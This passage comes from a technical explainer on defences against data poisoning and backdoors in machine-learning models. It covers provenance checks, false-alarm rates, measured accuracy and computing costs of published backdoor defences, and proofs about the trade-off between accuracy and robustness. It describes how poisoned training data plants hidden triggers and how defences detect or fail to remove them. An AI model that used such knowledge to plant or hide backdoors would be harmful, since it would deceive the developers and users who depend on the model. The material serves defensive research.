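The standard response is to keep provenance records, which list where each item came from, who collected it and what happened to it afterwards, and to support them with integrity checks. The compiler of a dataset computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and publishes the hashes. A developer who downloads the files can recompute the hashes and reject any file whose hash differs. This would stop the attack with expired domains if the compiler had recorded the hashes before the domains changed owners.

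But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded. If the attacker put a poisoned picture online before the dataset's compiler found it, the poisoned picture will match its hash. Strict checking also loses good data, because the hash no longer matches after a harmless change, such as a website compressing its pictures to save space. Records of origin are reliable only if whoever wrote them was honest, and even an honest record may show only that a file came from an anonymous upload.

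A digital signature can show who published a model and that nobody has changed it since, which protects users from a tampered copy. But if the publisher unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data, the signed model can still contain a backdoor. Even a proof that the publisher ran the agreed training program, of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, would not show that the data were clean.

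Provenance is most useful after someone has found a poisoned example. The developer can then look up its source and remove everything else that came from there, without having to recognise each poisoned item. A model already trained on that data would still need retraining or repair.

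## What defences cost when nobody is attacking

Most inputs come from ordinary users, and most systems go long periods without an attack. A defence still affects the system during those periods, and any harm it does to ordinary use is called its utility loss.

Accuracy is the easiest loss to measure. A developer can train one model on clean data in the usual way and another on the same data with a defence, test both on ordinary inputs, and subtract the second accuracy from the first. Many papers instead report a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs after someone has poisoned it and the defence has treated it. The two figures can differ a lot because some defences behave differently when there is no poison to find.

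| Form of loss | Example |
|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | A repaired sign reader misreads more ordinary signs |
| Discarded data | A filter deletes harmless training photographs |
| False alarms | A detector blocks a legitimate customer |
| Delay | A service queries its model many times before answering |
| Computing cost | A developer trains hundreds of models to hold a vote |
| Unequal losses | Most of the new errors affect one class or group |

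One defence can cause several of these losses. For example, splitting the training data among several models that vote on the answer lowers accuracy and requires running all of those models instead of one.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its detector catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other inputs. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

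In general, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are attacks, $t$ the share of attacks that the detector catches and $f$ the share of ordinary inputs that it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector looks excellent in a test where half the inputs are attacks.

| Attacks per million inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
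|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

If 100 of every million inputs are attacks, half the alarms will be real only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one ordinary input in 11,000. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary inputs would still raise 9,999 false alarms.

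How much the false alarms matter depends on how the service handles flagged inputs. If it blocks them all, it turns away 1% of its ordinary users' requests. If a person spends two minutes checking each one, the 10,089 alarms take about 336 hours. A quick second test can reduce the work. If it also catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. The improvement is smaller if the two detectors make many of the same mistakes, for example because both react to blurry pictures.

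How useful a detector's flags are depends on how many of the training images are poisoned. *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how well several defences pick out poisoned training images. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) found 90.9% of them on average and wrongly flagged 1.08% of the clean ones, close to the rates of the detector above. If 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are poisoned, those rates give 4,545 correct flags and 486 mistakes. If only five are poisoned, they give four or five correct flags and 540 mistakes.

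### How 183 papers report their costs

The fullest evidence on these losses comes from the November 2025 review by Abad and colleagues. They went through papers from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, and found 181 that proposed backdoor defences. They added two more, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because researchers often use them for comparison. They reviewed all 183 by hand and recorded what each one assumed, tested and measured.

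About 58% of defences consider an adaptive attacker, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Only about 5% of papers, or roughly nine, report running time. Most don't discuss how the defence affects a model that has no backdoor, although more have done so in recent years. A company comparing defences can therefore often find out how well they stopped the BadNets attack, but not how they would affect its system when nobody is attacking.

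The resources that defences need can also be hard to obtain. Abad and colleagues found that many defences need auxiliary models, which the defender often has to train from scratch. For defences that act before training, the next most common resource is poisoned data, so the defender needs examples of the attack in advance. Defences also commonly require clean training data, which the reviewers consider unrealistic for people who download models from public collections. They suggest that defences should work with similar data from outside the training set.

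The choice of tests may also understate how much accuracy the defences lose. More than 73% were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which have ten classes of tiny pictures, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of ordinary photographs. A defence that reduces accuracy only slightly on the simpler datasets may reduce it much more on ImageNet-1K. Researchers typically used three datasets and one to three types of model, most often from the ResNet family.

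### Clean accuracy without an attack

Abad and colleagues then ran about 15 defences themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, using four network designs and five attacks. They also ran the defences with no poisoning, which few researchers do.

On CIFAR-100, undefended models trained on unpoisoned data classified between 72.4% and 91.1% of test images correctly, depending on the design, and averaged 79.9%. The table compares the defences with that average. The last column shows how often attacks still succeeded when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

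| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | – |
| BaDExpert | 82.4% | 73.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| Spectral Signatures | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 33.2% |
| SCALE-UP | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 18.1% |
| CBD | 44.1% | 46.0% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 24.6% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 22.7% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 0.1% |

Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded about 74% of the time on average across all poisoning rates. BaDExpert reduced neither the model's accuracy nor the attacks' success rate. AIBD stopped almost every attack, but the resulting model was right less than 4% of the time. PDB and NAD offered the best compromises, but they lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points even when nobody was attacking, and about a third of attacks still worked.

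These gaps are approximate because the averages leave out some runs that failed. BaDExpert scored higher than the undefended average, but it probably didn't improve the models. Without VGG-19, the weakest of the four designs, the undefended average is also 82.4%, so BaDExpert's missing runs may be the VGG-19 ones. Missing runs can't explain AIBD's low score, because even the weakest undefended design reached 72.4%.

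The results on ImageNet-1K were worse. Undefended models without poisoning averaged 69.3%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, no poisoning | Clean accuracy, 1% poisoned | Attack success, 1% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift | 70.9% | 70.8% | 0.2% |
| BaDExpert | 78.7% | 76.8% | 57.3% |
| ABL | 69.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CBD | 31.2% | 32.7% | 27.8% |
| SCALE-UP | 20.2% | 19.6% | 84.7% |
| Trap and Replace | 14.7% | 14.6% | 2.9% |
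| I-BAU | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| NAD | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |

Every method except Meta-Sift either left the backdoor active or ruined accuracy, and some did both. With 1,000 classes, random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.1%. ABL did not reduce accuracy when no data was poisoned, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when just 0.5% of the data was poisoned, so anyone who tested it only on clean data would miss the problem.

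Meta-Sift's success on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with its 12.6% on CIFAR-100. By default it selects only 1,000 images as clean, which is ten per class on CIFAR-100 but would be one per class on ImageNet, so the small selection can't fully explain the CIFAR-100 result. A company couldn't have predicted either result from the other.

Abad and colleagues also propose a score for how consistently a defence works across datasets, where lower is meant to be better. For each experiment, the score is the average distance of the datasets' attack success rates from their mean. If attacks succeed 10%, 20% and 60% of the time on three datasets, the mean is 30%, the distances are 20, 10 and 30 points, and the score is 20. Both I-BAU and Trap and Replace had scores among the three best, but largely because they had damaged the ImageNet models so badly that few attacks could succeed.

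### Default settings and tuned ones

The main weakness of this comparison is that the researchers ran every defence with the default settings in its published code. Those defaults usually came from experiments on smaller datasets. Abad and colleagues consider using the defaults the only fair and realistic choice, but they acknowledge that it "may (and probably did)" lead them to underestimate several defences.

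Yin and colleagues, who designed AIBD, got much better results when they tested it and other defences on CIFAR-10 without any poisoning.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, tested by Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-100, tested by Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 79.9% |
| AIBD | 87.3% | 3.6% |
| NAD | 86.2% | 68.3% |
| CBD | 79.9% | 44.1% |
| ABL | 66.8% | 79.9% |

AIBD lowered accuracy by one point in its designers' study and by 76 points in a second study, which used default settings and a harder dataset. ABL, by contrast, lost more accuracy than any other defence in the first study and none in the second. Some of this variation must come from the datasets and network designs, but it is too large for a single figure to describe how much accuracy either defence loses.

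These two defences can reduce accuracy when there is no attack because of how they work. ABL always picks out 1% of the training examples and makes the model unlearn them. Yin and colleagues point out that if none of the data is poisoned, the model unlearns correct examples. In their tests, ABL's clean accuracy averaged 81% across six attacks but was 67% with no attack.

AIBD relies on poisoned images being harder to turn into adversarial examples. It has four steps:

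1. The defender trains a model on all the data, poisoned or not.
2. They alter each training image a little at a time until the model's answer changes, and record how many steps this took and what the new answer was.
3. They treat the 20% of images that took the most steps as poisoned and replace their labels with the new answers. For a poisoned image, the new answer is often what the picture really shows.
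4. They train a new model on the result. If its accuracy is clearly worse than before, they try again with 18%, then 16%, and so on down to 2%.

On clean data, every label the defence replaces was correct, and the new one is wrong. Starting at 20% mislabels 10,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, and even the lowest setting mislabels 1,000. The search limits the damage because the defender can see accuracy recover as they lower the percentage.

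This is a sensible way to tune, but it relies on assumptions. Yin and colleagues start at 20% because poisoning rates are usually lower than that. They note that a defender can't see the attack success rate, so the search uses accuracy alone and picks the largest percentage at which accuracy stays stable. In their example, that percentage was close to the true poisoning rate of 10%. With a much smaller rate, accuracy would presumably be little help in telling whether any poisoned images remained.

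*Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports similarly good results for I-BAU. On CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean examples, the defence lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 to 2.5 points across seven attacks with a single target class. On road signs, accuracy rose slightly because the defender had extra clean data to train on. But with only 100 clean examples, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

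These models all had backdoors, so the figures don't measure how much accuracy a clean model would lose. The CIFAR-10 results also depended on knowing when to stop I-BAU, because each further round can lower accuracy. Zeng and colleagues reported the result at the point where accuracy had fallen to about the level of the most effective rival defence. To identify that rival, they had to know how often the attack succeeded after each defence, which a defender without the trigger can't measure.

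The accuracy lost after I-BAU varied much more in another comparison. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports results for six attacks on CIFAR-10 models that were 90% to 93% accurate before any repair. Accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 91.5% after I-BAU and from 80.8% to 93.3% after NAD, but two of the attacks still worked at least 80% of the time after NAD. The paper proposes a rival method, so its researchers had less reason than I-BAU's designers to find the best settings for I-BAU.

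Such sensitivity appears to be common. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large set of standard tests, changed one important setting at a time in each defence and found that most defences were sensitive to a few of these settings. An earlier version reports that some defences work best only at particular values. The tests used BadNets and one other attack at a 5% poisoning rate, so they don't show whether the best values would be the same for a different attack.

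Anyone with trustworthy test data can measure accuracy. A defender who ran NAD on ImageNet and got a model that was no more accurate than guessing would notice at once and try gentler settings, so the worst figures from Abad and colleagues overstate how much accuracy a careful company would lose. But gentler settings may leave the backdoor in place without the defender noticing. Tuning for both accuracy and security therefore requires either the real attack or a stand-in that behaves like it.

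*Mithridates* (2023) treats choosing training settings as a search with two goals, high accuracy on the main task and strong resistance to backdoors. Ordinary settings, such as how fast the model learns, affect both, and settings that block backdoors can badly reduce accuracy. Developers already search for good settings in most projects, so they can add backdoor resistance to that search. They still need a test attack to measure resistance, and the quality of the result depends on which attack they choose.

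Designers can also try to make tuning unnecessary. *BaDExpert* (2023) describes an input detector whose threshold may need to differ between models and attacks. With one fixed threshold on CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 5 points. The same detector did much worse on CIFAR-100 with default settings. Even on CIFAR-10, a 5-point loss could mean 50,000 more wrong or refused answers in a million ordinary requests.

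*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) describes a defence with a setting that depends on the strength of the attack, which the defender doesn't know. The defence therefore combines several models with different values of the setting, which requires more computing but removes the need to know the attack's strength in advance.

Some recent papers report hardly any loss of accuracy. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) present HARVEY, which trains a reference model to learn the backdoor and uses it to pick out the poisoned examples. They report almost complete removal with negligible loss of accuracy. On a clean dataset, however, the reference model would have no backdoor to learn and might pick out ordinary examples instead.

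### Discarded training data

Filters that delete suspicious examples can throw away a lot of good data. In their tests of SAGE, Han and colleagues counted the images each filter removed from CIFAR-10 when 500 of the 50,000 were poisoned. The table shows the results for one attack on models trained from scratch. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 95% of the time and accuracy was 94.9%.

| Filter | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
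|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

EPIC deleted 40% of the dataset. Deleting as many images at random would have removed about 200 poisoned ones, more than three times as many as EPIC removed. The attack still almost always failed against EPIC, probably because the filter removed images that the attack depended on or disrupted it in some other way. SAGE and EPIC look equally good if you compare only attack success rates.

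Accuracy didn't fall in proportion to the number of images removed. It fell 5 points when SAGE deleted less than 2% of the data, and 7 points when EPIC deleted 40%. So it must matter which images a filter removes, and differences in retraining may matter too. In a separate test on backdoors, another filter, FLARE, stopped most attacks but left the models only 46% to 55% accurate, compared with about 95% without it.

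Some filters delete data even if none of it is poisoned. Meta-Sift, as Han and colleagues set it up, would discard 1,000 images from a clean dataset. FLARE splits the data into two groups and treats the more stable one as poisoned, so it always flags some data. SAGE avoids this problem only because it can't run until someone has confirmed some poisoned examples.

Deleting 2% of the images may not matter in a large collection of web photographs, but it matters more to a hospital with 300 scans of a rare disease, especially if the filter flags rare cases as suspicious.

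### Losses that fall on some classes or groups

An average error rate can hide a serious loss for a small group. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary voice commands, the rate could be 1% for everyone, or it could be 0.5% for 95% of speakers and 10.5% for the remaining 5%, perhaps those with an uncommon accent. The system would then be much less useful to that 5%.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens with backdoor defences, and the best available is indirect. None of the ten metrics that Abad and colleagues found most often in the literature breaks results down by class or group.

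The SAGE filter wrongly deleted far more clean images when its verified clean examples didn't cover the ten classes evenly. Han and colleagues found that even coverage mattered more than the number of examples. They don't report which classes lost the images, but classes with few or no verified examples seem the most likely, since the filter has little evidence that their images are clean.

Even balanced examples may not prevent the damage from concentrating in one class. SAGE deletes images that resemble the confirmed poisoned ones, which in the tests came from the class that the attacker had used. Deleting 400 clean images from CIFAR-10 would remove less than 1% of each class if they were spread evenly. If all 400 came from the attacked class, which has 4,500 clean images left, that class would lose 9% of its clean images.

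Preparation steps can also harm some classes more than others. NAD's standard procedure randomly flips training images horizontally, which is harmless for pictures of cats and trucks. But flipping a "keep left" road sign produces what looks like "keep right", still labelled "keep left". Zeng and colleagues found that NAD cut accuracy on road signs from about 98% to between 10% and 48%, which they attribute to the flipping. Losses that large must have affected many kinds of sign, but a milder version of the same mistake could ruin accuracy on a few direction signs while barely changing the average.

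The same risk applies to any defence that treats unusual data as suspicious, including trimming and robust averaging in federated learning. People from groups that are rare in the data are more likely to look like outliers, so a defender should check accuracy and false alarms separately for each group. These checks need enough examples from each group, which the dataset may not have.

### Running time and memory

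Defences that screen inputs need extra computing for every answer, whereas those that repair a model need it only once. The voice-command detector STEP, for instance, makes 26 extra queries for each recording. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, a million recordings take under six hours to process without the detector and 150 hours with it. A service can run the queries in parallel to avoid the delay, but it still has to pay for the extra computing.

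Repair times vary widely. Zeng and colleagues measured how long six methods took to bring attack success below 20% on small images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | Road signs, 43 classes |
|---|---|---|
| I-BAU | 7 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Fine-Pruning | 45 seconds | 84 seconds |
| NAD | 80 seconds | 79 seconds |
| DeepInspect | 394 seconds | 472 seconds |
| Neural Cleanse | 385 seconds | 1,865 seconds |
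| TABOR | 1,123 seconds | 3,530 seconds |

Even the slowest method took only about an hour, which hardly matters for a model that will be in use for months. But Neural Cleanse and TABOR search each class separately, so their running time grows with the number of classes. Neural Cleanse took about 43 seconds per class on road signs. At that rate, 1,000 classes would take about 12 hours, and larger images and models would take longer. The timings also cover only the period until the attack is weak enough. A defender who can't measure attack success doesn't know when to stop and may run the method for much longer.

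In the larger tests by Abad and colleagues, compatibility clustering, AIBD and PDB sometimes failed to finish within 10 hours. On ImageNet-1K, several runs timed out after 10 or 24 hours, and others failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. PDB offered one of the best compromises on CIFAR-100 but produced no usable result on ImageNet.

The 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. That total excludes timeouts and two of the slower detectors. Some defences ran faster on clean models, but others took longer, perhaps because they kept searching for a backdoor that wasn't there. A company that times a defence only on poisoned models could therefore underestimate how long it takes on clean ones.

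Repeated tests add to the work of deploying a defence. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against the same weak BadNets attack on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied considerably for more than half. A defender can usually estimate the loss of accuracy from one run, but may need many to estimate how much protection the defence gives.

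## The trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Backdoor defences vary so much that no single figure describes what they cost. The pattern is more regular for adversarial examples, because models trained to resist them usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Researchers disagree about whether this has to be so, and the debate often mixes up three claims:

- Today's robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones.
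- Some problems force a trade-off on every possible model.
- All realistic problems do.

Measurements can settle whether today's models trade accuracy for robustness, and one proven example is enough to show that some problems force this trade-off. The claim that all realistic problems force it is much harder to support, because nobody has an exact description of real data such as photographs. That claim matters most to defenders because, if it is true, better training can reduce the loss of accuracy but never remove it.

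### How much accuracy robust models lose

The loss of accuracy depends heavily on the task. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) compared ordinary and adversarial training on four image collections. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so an attack of size 0.031 can change each value by up to about 8 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

| Images | Attack size | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Under attack, ordinary | Under attack, adversarial |
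|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 86.0% | 98.0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 95.9% | 91.7% | 2.7% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.8% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 43.5% |
| Some classes of ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.5% | 90.3% | 7.9% | 82.3% |

Making the model robust did not reduce its accuracy on digits, but on CIFAR-10 it lost ten points and made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. Accuracy fell even more on the full ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 lost more than 20 points in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. The figures for accuracy under attack come from a fairly weak ten-step search, so true robust accuracy may be lower.

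Recent results follow the same pattern. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell two kinds of picture apart after seeing labelled examples of each. On pictures from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 53% and lowered clean accuracy from 77% to 67%. With two classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right about half the time, so 53% is a poor result for a loss of ten points. The results were much better on Caltech-256, another collection of pictures. Accuracy under attack rose from 24% to 62%, and the fall in clean accuracy, from 78% to 75%, was no larger than the variation between runs.

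### A task that forces a choice

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a trade-off can be unavoidable. The proof uses a task much like the one Tramèr and Boneh used to show that resisting one kind of alteration can conflict with resisting another. One strong feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, with probability $p$ and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features are normally distributed with a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

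Suppose $p$ is 0.95, and there are again 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.03$. Together, the weak features almost always indicate the correct label, but an attacker who may change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can make them indicate the wrong one while hardly affecting the strong feature.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

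This is because the strong feature is wrong in 500 of every 10,000 examples, while a classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes. When the strong feature is wrong, the classifier has to use the weak features to get the answer right. It can therefore agree with the strong feature in at most 100 of those 500 examples, or 20%.

The attacker reverses the weak features in all 10,000 examples. This creates conflicts in the 9,500 examples where the strong feature is correct. The classifier can't distinguish these from natural conflicts, so it follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, which gives 1,900 correct answers. In the other 500 examples, both kinds of feature are now wrong. If all 100 of the classifier's original mistakes were on natural conflicts, it always follows the features when they agree, so it gets these 500 wrong. Its robust accuracy is then 19%. Any other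 distribution of the 100 mistakes gives a lower figure.

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and robust accuracy. Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore lowers robust accuracy by at least 76 points, to 19% or less. More data can't help, because this limit applies even to a classifier built from the exact probabilities.

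Ordinary training falls at the least robust end of this table. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, on tasks like this, a standard linear method has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while the adversarial version of the same method reaches $p$ on both. A defender who expects attacks would accept losing a few points of clean accuracy here, but one who expects none would not.

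### Mistakes and near misses

A model can fail under attack in two ways: it may already be wrong about the original input, or it may be right but so close to changing its answer that a small alteration is enough. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is 1 minus the robust accuracy, and the natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is 1 minus the clean accuracy. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter to make it wrong. If a model misclassifies 60 of 1,000 pictures and an attacker can change its answer on another 400, the natural error is 6%, the boundary error is 40%, and the robust error is their sum, 46%.

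This equation holds for every model, so it doesn't prove that a trade-off exists. A better model could reduce both parts at once. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an example in which that is impossible. The inputs are points spread evenly along a line, and the label alternates between two classes in segments of length $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every segment correctly has no natural error, but an attacker who can move any point by $\varepsilon$ can push it into the next segment, so the robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has an error of 50% with or without an attack, which is the lowest possible robust error.

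The example is rather artificial because a point that moves into the next stripe really does belong to the other class, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds faint noise to it.

The equation led to a widely used training method called TRADES. It looks for a model $f$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(f(X)Y) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\!\left(\frac{f(X)f(X')}{\lambda}\right)\right]$$

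Here $\phi$ is a loss that is small when its argument is large and positive. The first term is small when the model's output $f(X)$ has the same sign as the correct label $Y$. The second term is small when the model gives the same answer to the original input $X$ and the altered input $X'$, whether or not that answer is right. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to robustness. Zhang and colleagues report a robust accuracy of about 57%, while none of the defences that Athalye and colleagues reviewed exceeded about 47%. The method also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

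The weighting lets a developer choose how much accuracy to give up, but only within a narrow range. When Yang and colleagues increased the weight on robustness sixfold, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only half a point and accuracy under attack rose by five. But even with the smallest weight they tried, the model was nine points less accurate than one trained normally. On the ImageNet classes, the same increase lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised accuracy under attack by 2.2.

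### Conditions that make the loss unavoidable

A later paper, *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022), proves that when each class's inputs follow a bell curve of the same width, the trade-off depends on whether the classes are equally common. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust, but if one class is more common than the other, no classifier can be both the most accurate and the most robust.

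Suppose a blood test gives healthy people an average score of 1 and ill people an average of $-1$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and 90% of people are healthy. The most accurate rule is to diagnose illness in anyone who scores below about $-1.1$. If an attacker can shift each score by 0.5, the cut-off for the most robust rule is about $-2.2$.

| Cut-off | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ill people missed, no attack |
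|---|---|---|---|
| $-1.1$, most accurate | 93.0% | 87.8% | 54% |
| $-2.2$, most robust | 91.1% | 90.1% | 88% |

The cut-off moves because most people are healthy, so protecting their results adds more to the total. Clean accuracy falls by only two points, but the test now misses nearly all the ill people. With three classes, the most robust classifier may never predict one of them. In one example by Dobriban and colleagues, this happens to the middle class, which makes up 30% of the data.

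Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, doesn't assume bell curves. The argument for classification starts from an input whose answer some permitted alteration can change. The original and the altered version have the same correct label but get different answers, so at least one answer is wrong. If $B$ is the share of such inputs, then

$$R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{rob}} \ge B$$

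If an attacker can change a model's answer on 30% of inputs, its natural and robust errors must add up to at least 30%, so the robust error is at least 15%. To keep both errors low, a model must give answers that don't change when most inputs are altered slightly. If no such model is close to the most accurate one, accuracy suffers.

The same reasoning applies to regression, where the model predicts a number. Bahmani finds that when the answer is a power of a weighted sum of the features, robustness gets harder as the power rises, because higher powers magnify small changes. For example, increasing 2 to 2.1 adds only 0.1, but it adds about 1.3 to the cube. Beyond a certain attack size, a robust model must lose a lot of accuracy. These bounds apply to any data, but using them for photographs requires knowing how steady the most accurate models' predictions can be. Bahmani also warns against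 drawing general conclusions from simple models, which most of the proofs cover.

Kumano's theorem from October 2026 gives an exact condition for one family of tasks. A transformer trains on many two-class tasks in which the features follow bell curves. It then receives labelled examples of a new task in its input and classifies further items without any change to its parameters. With enough layers, tasks and examples, adversarial training brings it as close as one likes to the best possible robust accuracy on tasks it has never seen. The most robust classifier gives feature $i$ a weight of

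$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average for the positive class, $\lambda_i$ is its variance, and $\tau$ grows with the size of the attack. (The formula is this simple when the features vary independently.) Without an attack, $\tau$ is zero and steady features get large weights. As $\tau$ grows, differences in variance matter less, and the classifier relies more on features with large averages.

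If all the informative features have the same variance, a larger $\tau$ shrinks every weight by the same factor, so the answers stay the same and clean accuracy doesn't fall. If the variances differ, the answers change and clean accuracy falls, even with unlimited data.

Clean accuracy can fall a lot. Suppose one feature has a mean of 0.3 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean equal to the label and a standard deviation of 1. With $\tau = 0$, the weights are 30 and 1, and clean accuracy is 99.9%. With $\tau = 1$, which corresponds to an $\ell_2$ attack of size 0.58, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.5. Clean accuracy falls to 88%, but accuracy under that attack rises from 1% to 69%.

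Real features surely differ in how much they vary, so the condition for losing accuracy looks easy to meet. But the theorem covers transformers with a simplified form of attention, and it requires every task to have the same averages and variances, apart from a rotation. For linear classifiers, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, find that a defender can protect some directions in the data without losing accuracy, but that protecting others reduces it.

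### Whether photographs force a trade-off

Yang and colleagues argue that common image datasets don't require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single colour value.

| Images | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 |
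| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Some classes of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures for house numbers and ImageNet leave out a few duplicates and very noisy pictures. Even if an attacker moves two CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes towards each other by 0.031 each, they remain at least 0.15 apart, so no altered picture can be confused with one from another class.

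If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest possible picture. An input altered by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the answer doesn't change.

This also answers part of the argument by Tsipras and colleagues. Their classes overlap, because bell curves extend indefinitely and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Their ceiling also applies only if the attacker can change each feature by at least $2\eta$. If the attacker in the example with 10,000 weak features could change each one by only 0.01, averaging them would still give the right answer about 98% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic".

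The measurements don't fully support that conclusion. The classifier in the proof is defined using the location of every possible picture of each class, including pictures that nobody has taken, whereas a real model has only its training set. A new photograph of a dog may be more than 0.2 from every cat in the training set and just as far from every dog, so its distance from the cats doesn't help to identify it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee accuracy on the full range of pictures, and that curated collections may give a false sense of security.

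Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust at recognising images. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, point out that people recognise most pictures correctly and aren't affected by tiny alterations. However, Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust model could be as accurate as a person but might still be less accurate than the best ordinary model.

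Some realistic problems probably don't force a serious trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and recognising everyday objects appears to be one of them. Even there, a small loss of accuracy may be unavoidable. An unavoidable loss is more likely in tasks where the classes overlap, such as predicting loan repayment, where two applicants can have identical records but only one may repay.

### A shortage of data

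If a robust and accurate classifier exists, current training methods don't produce it. The main suspected cause is a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model resisted the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 44% of new ones. The network was flexible enough to be robust on the images it was trained on, but much of that robustness didn't generalise.

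*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust learning can need much more data than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of model. Prach and Lampert describe its simplest case, in which one training example is enough for an accurate classifier but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of features.

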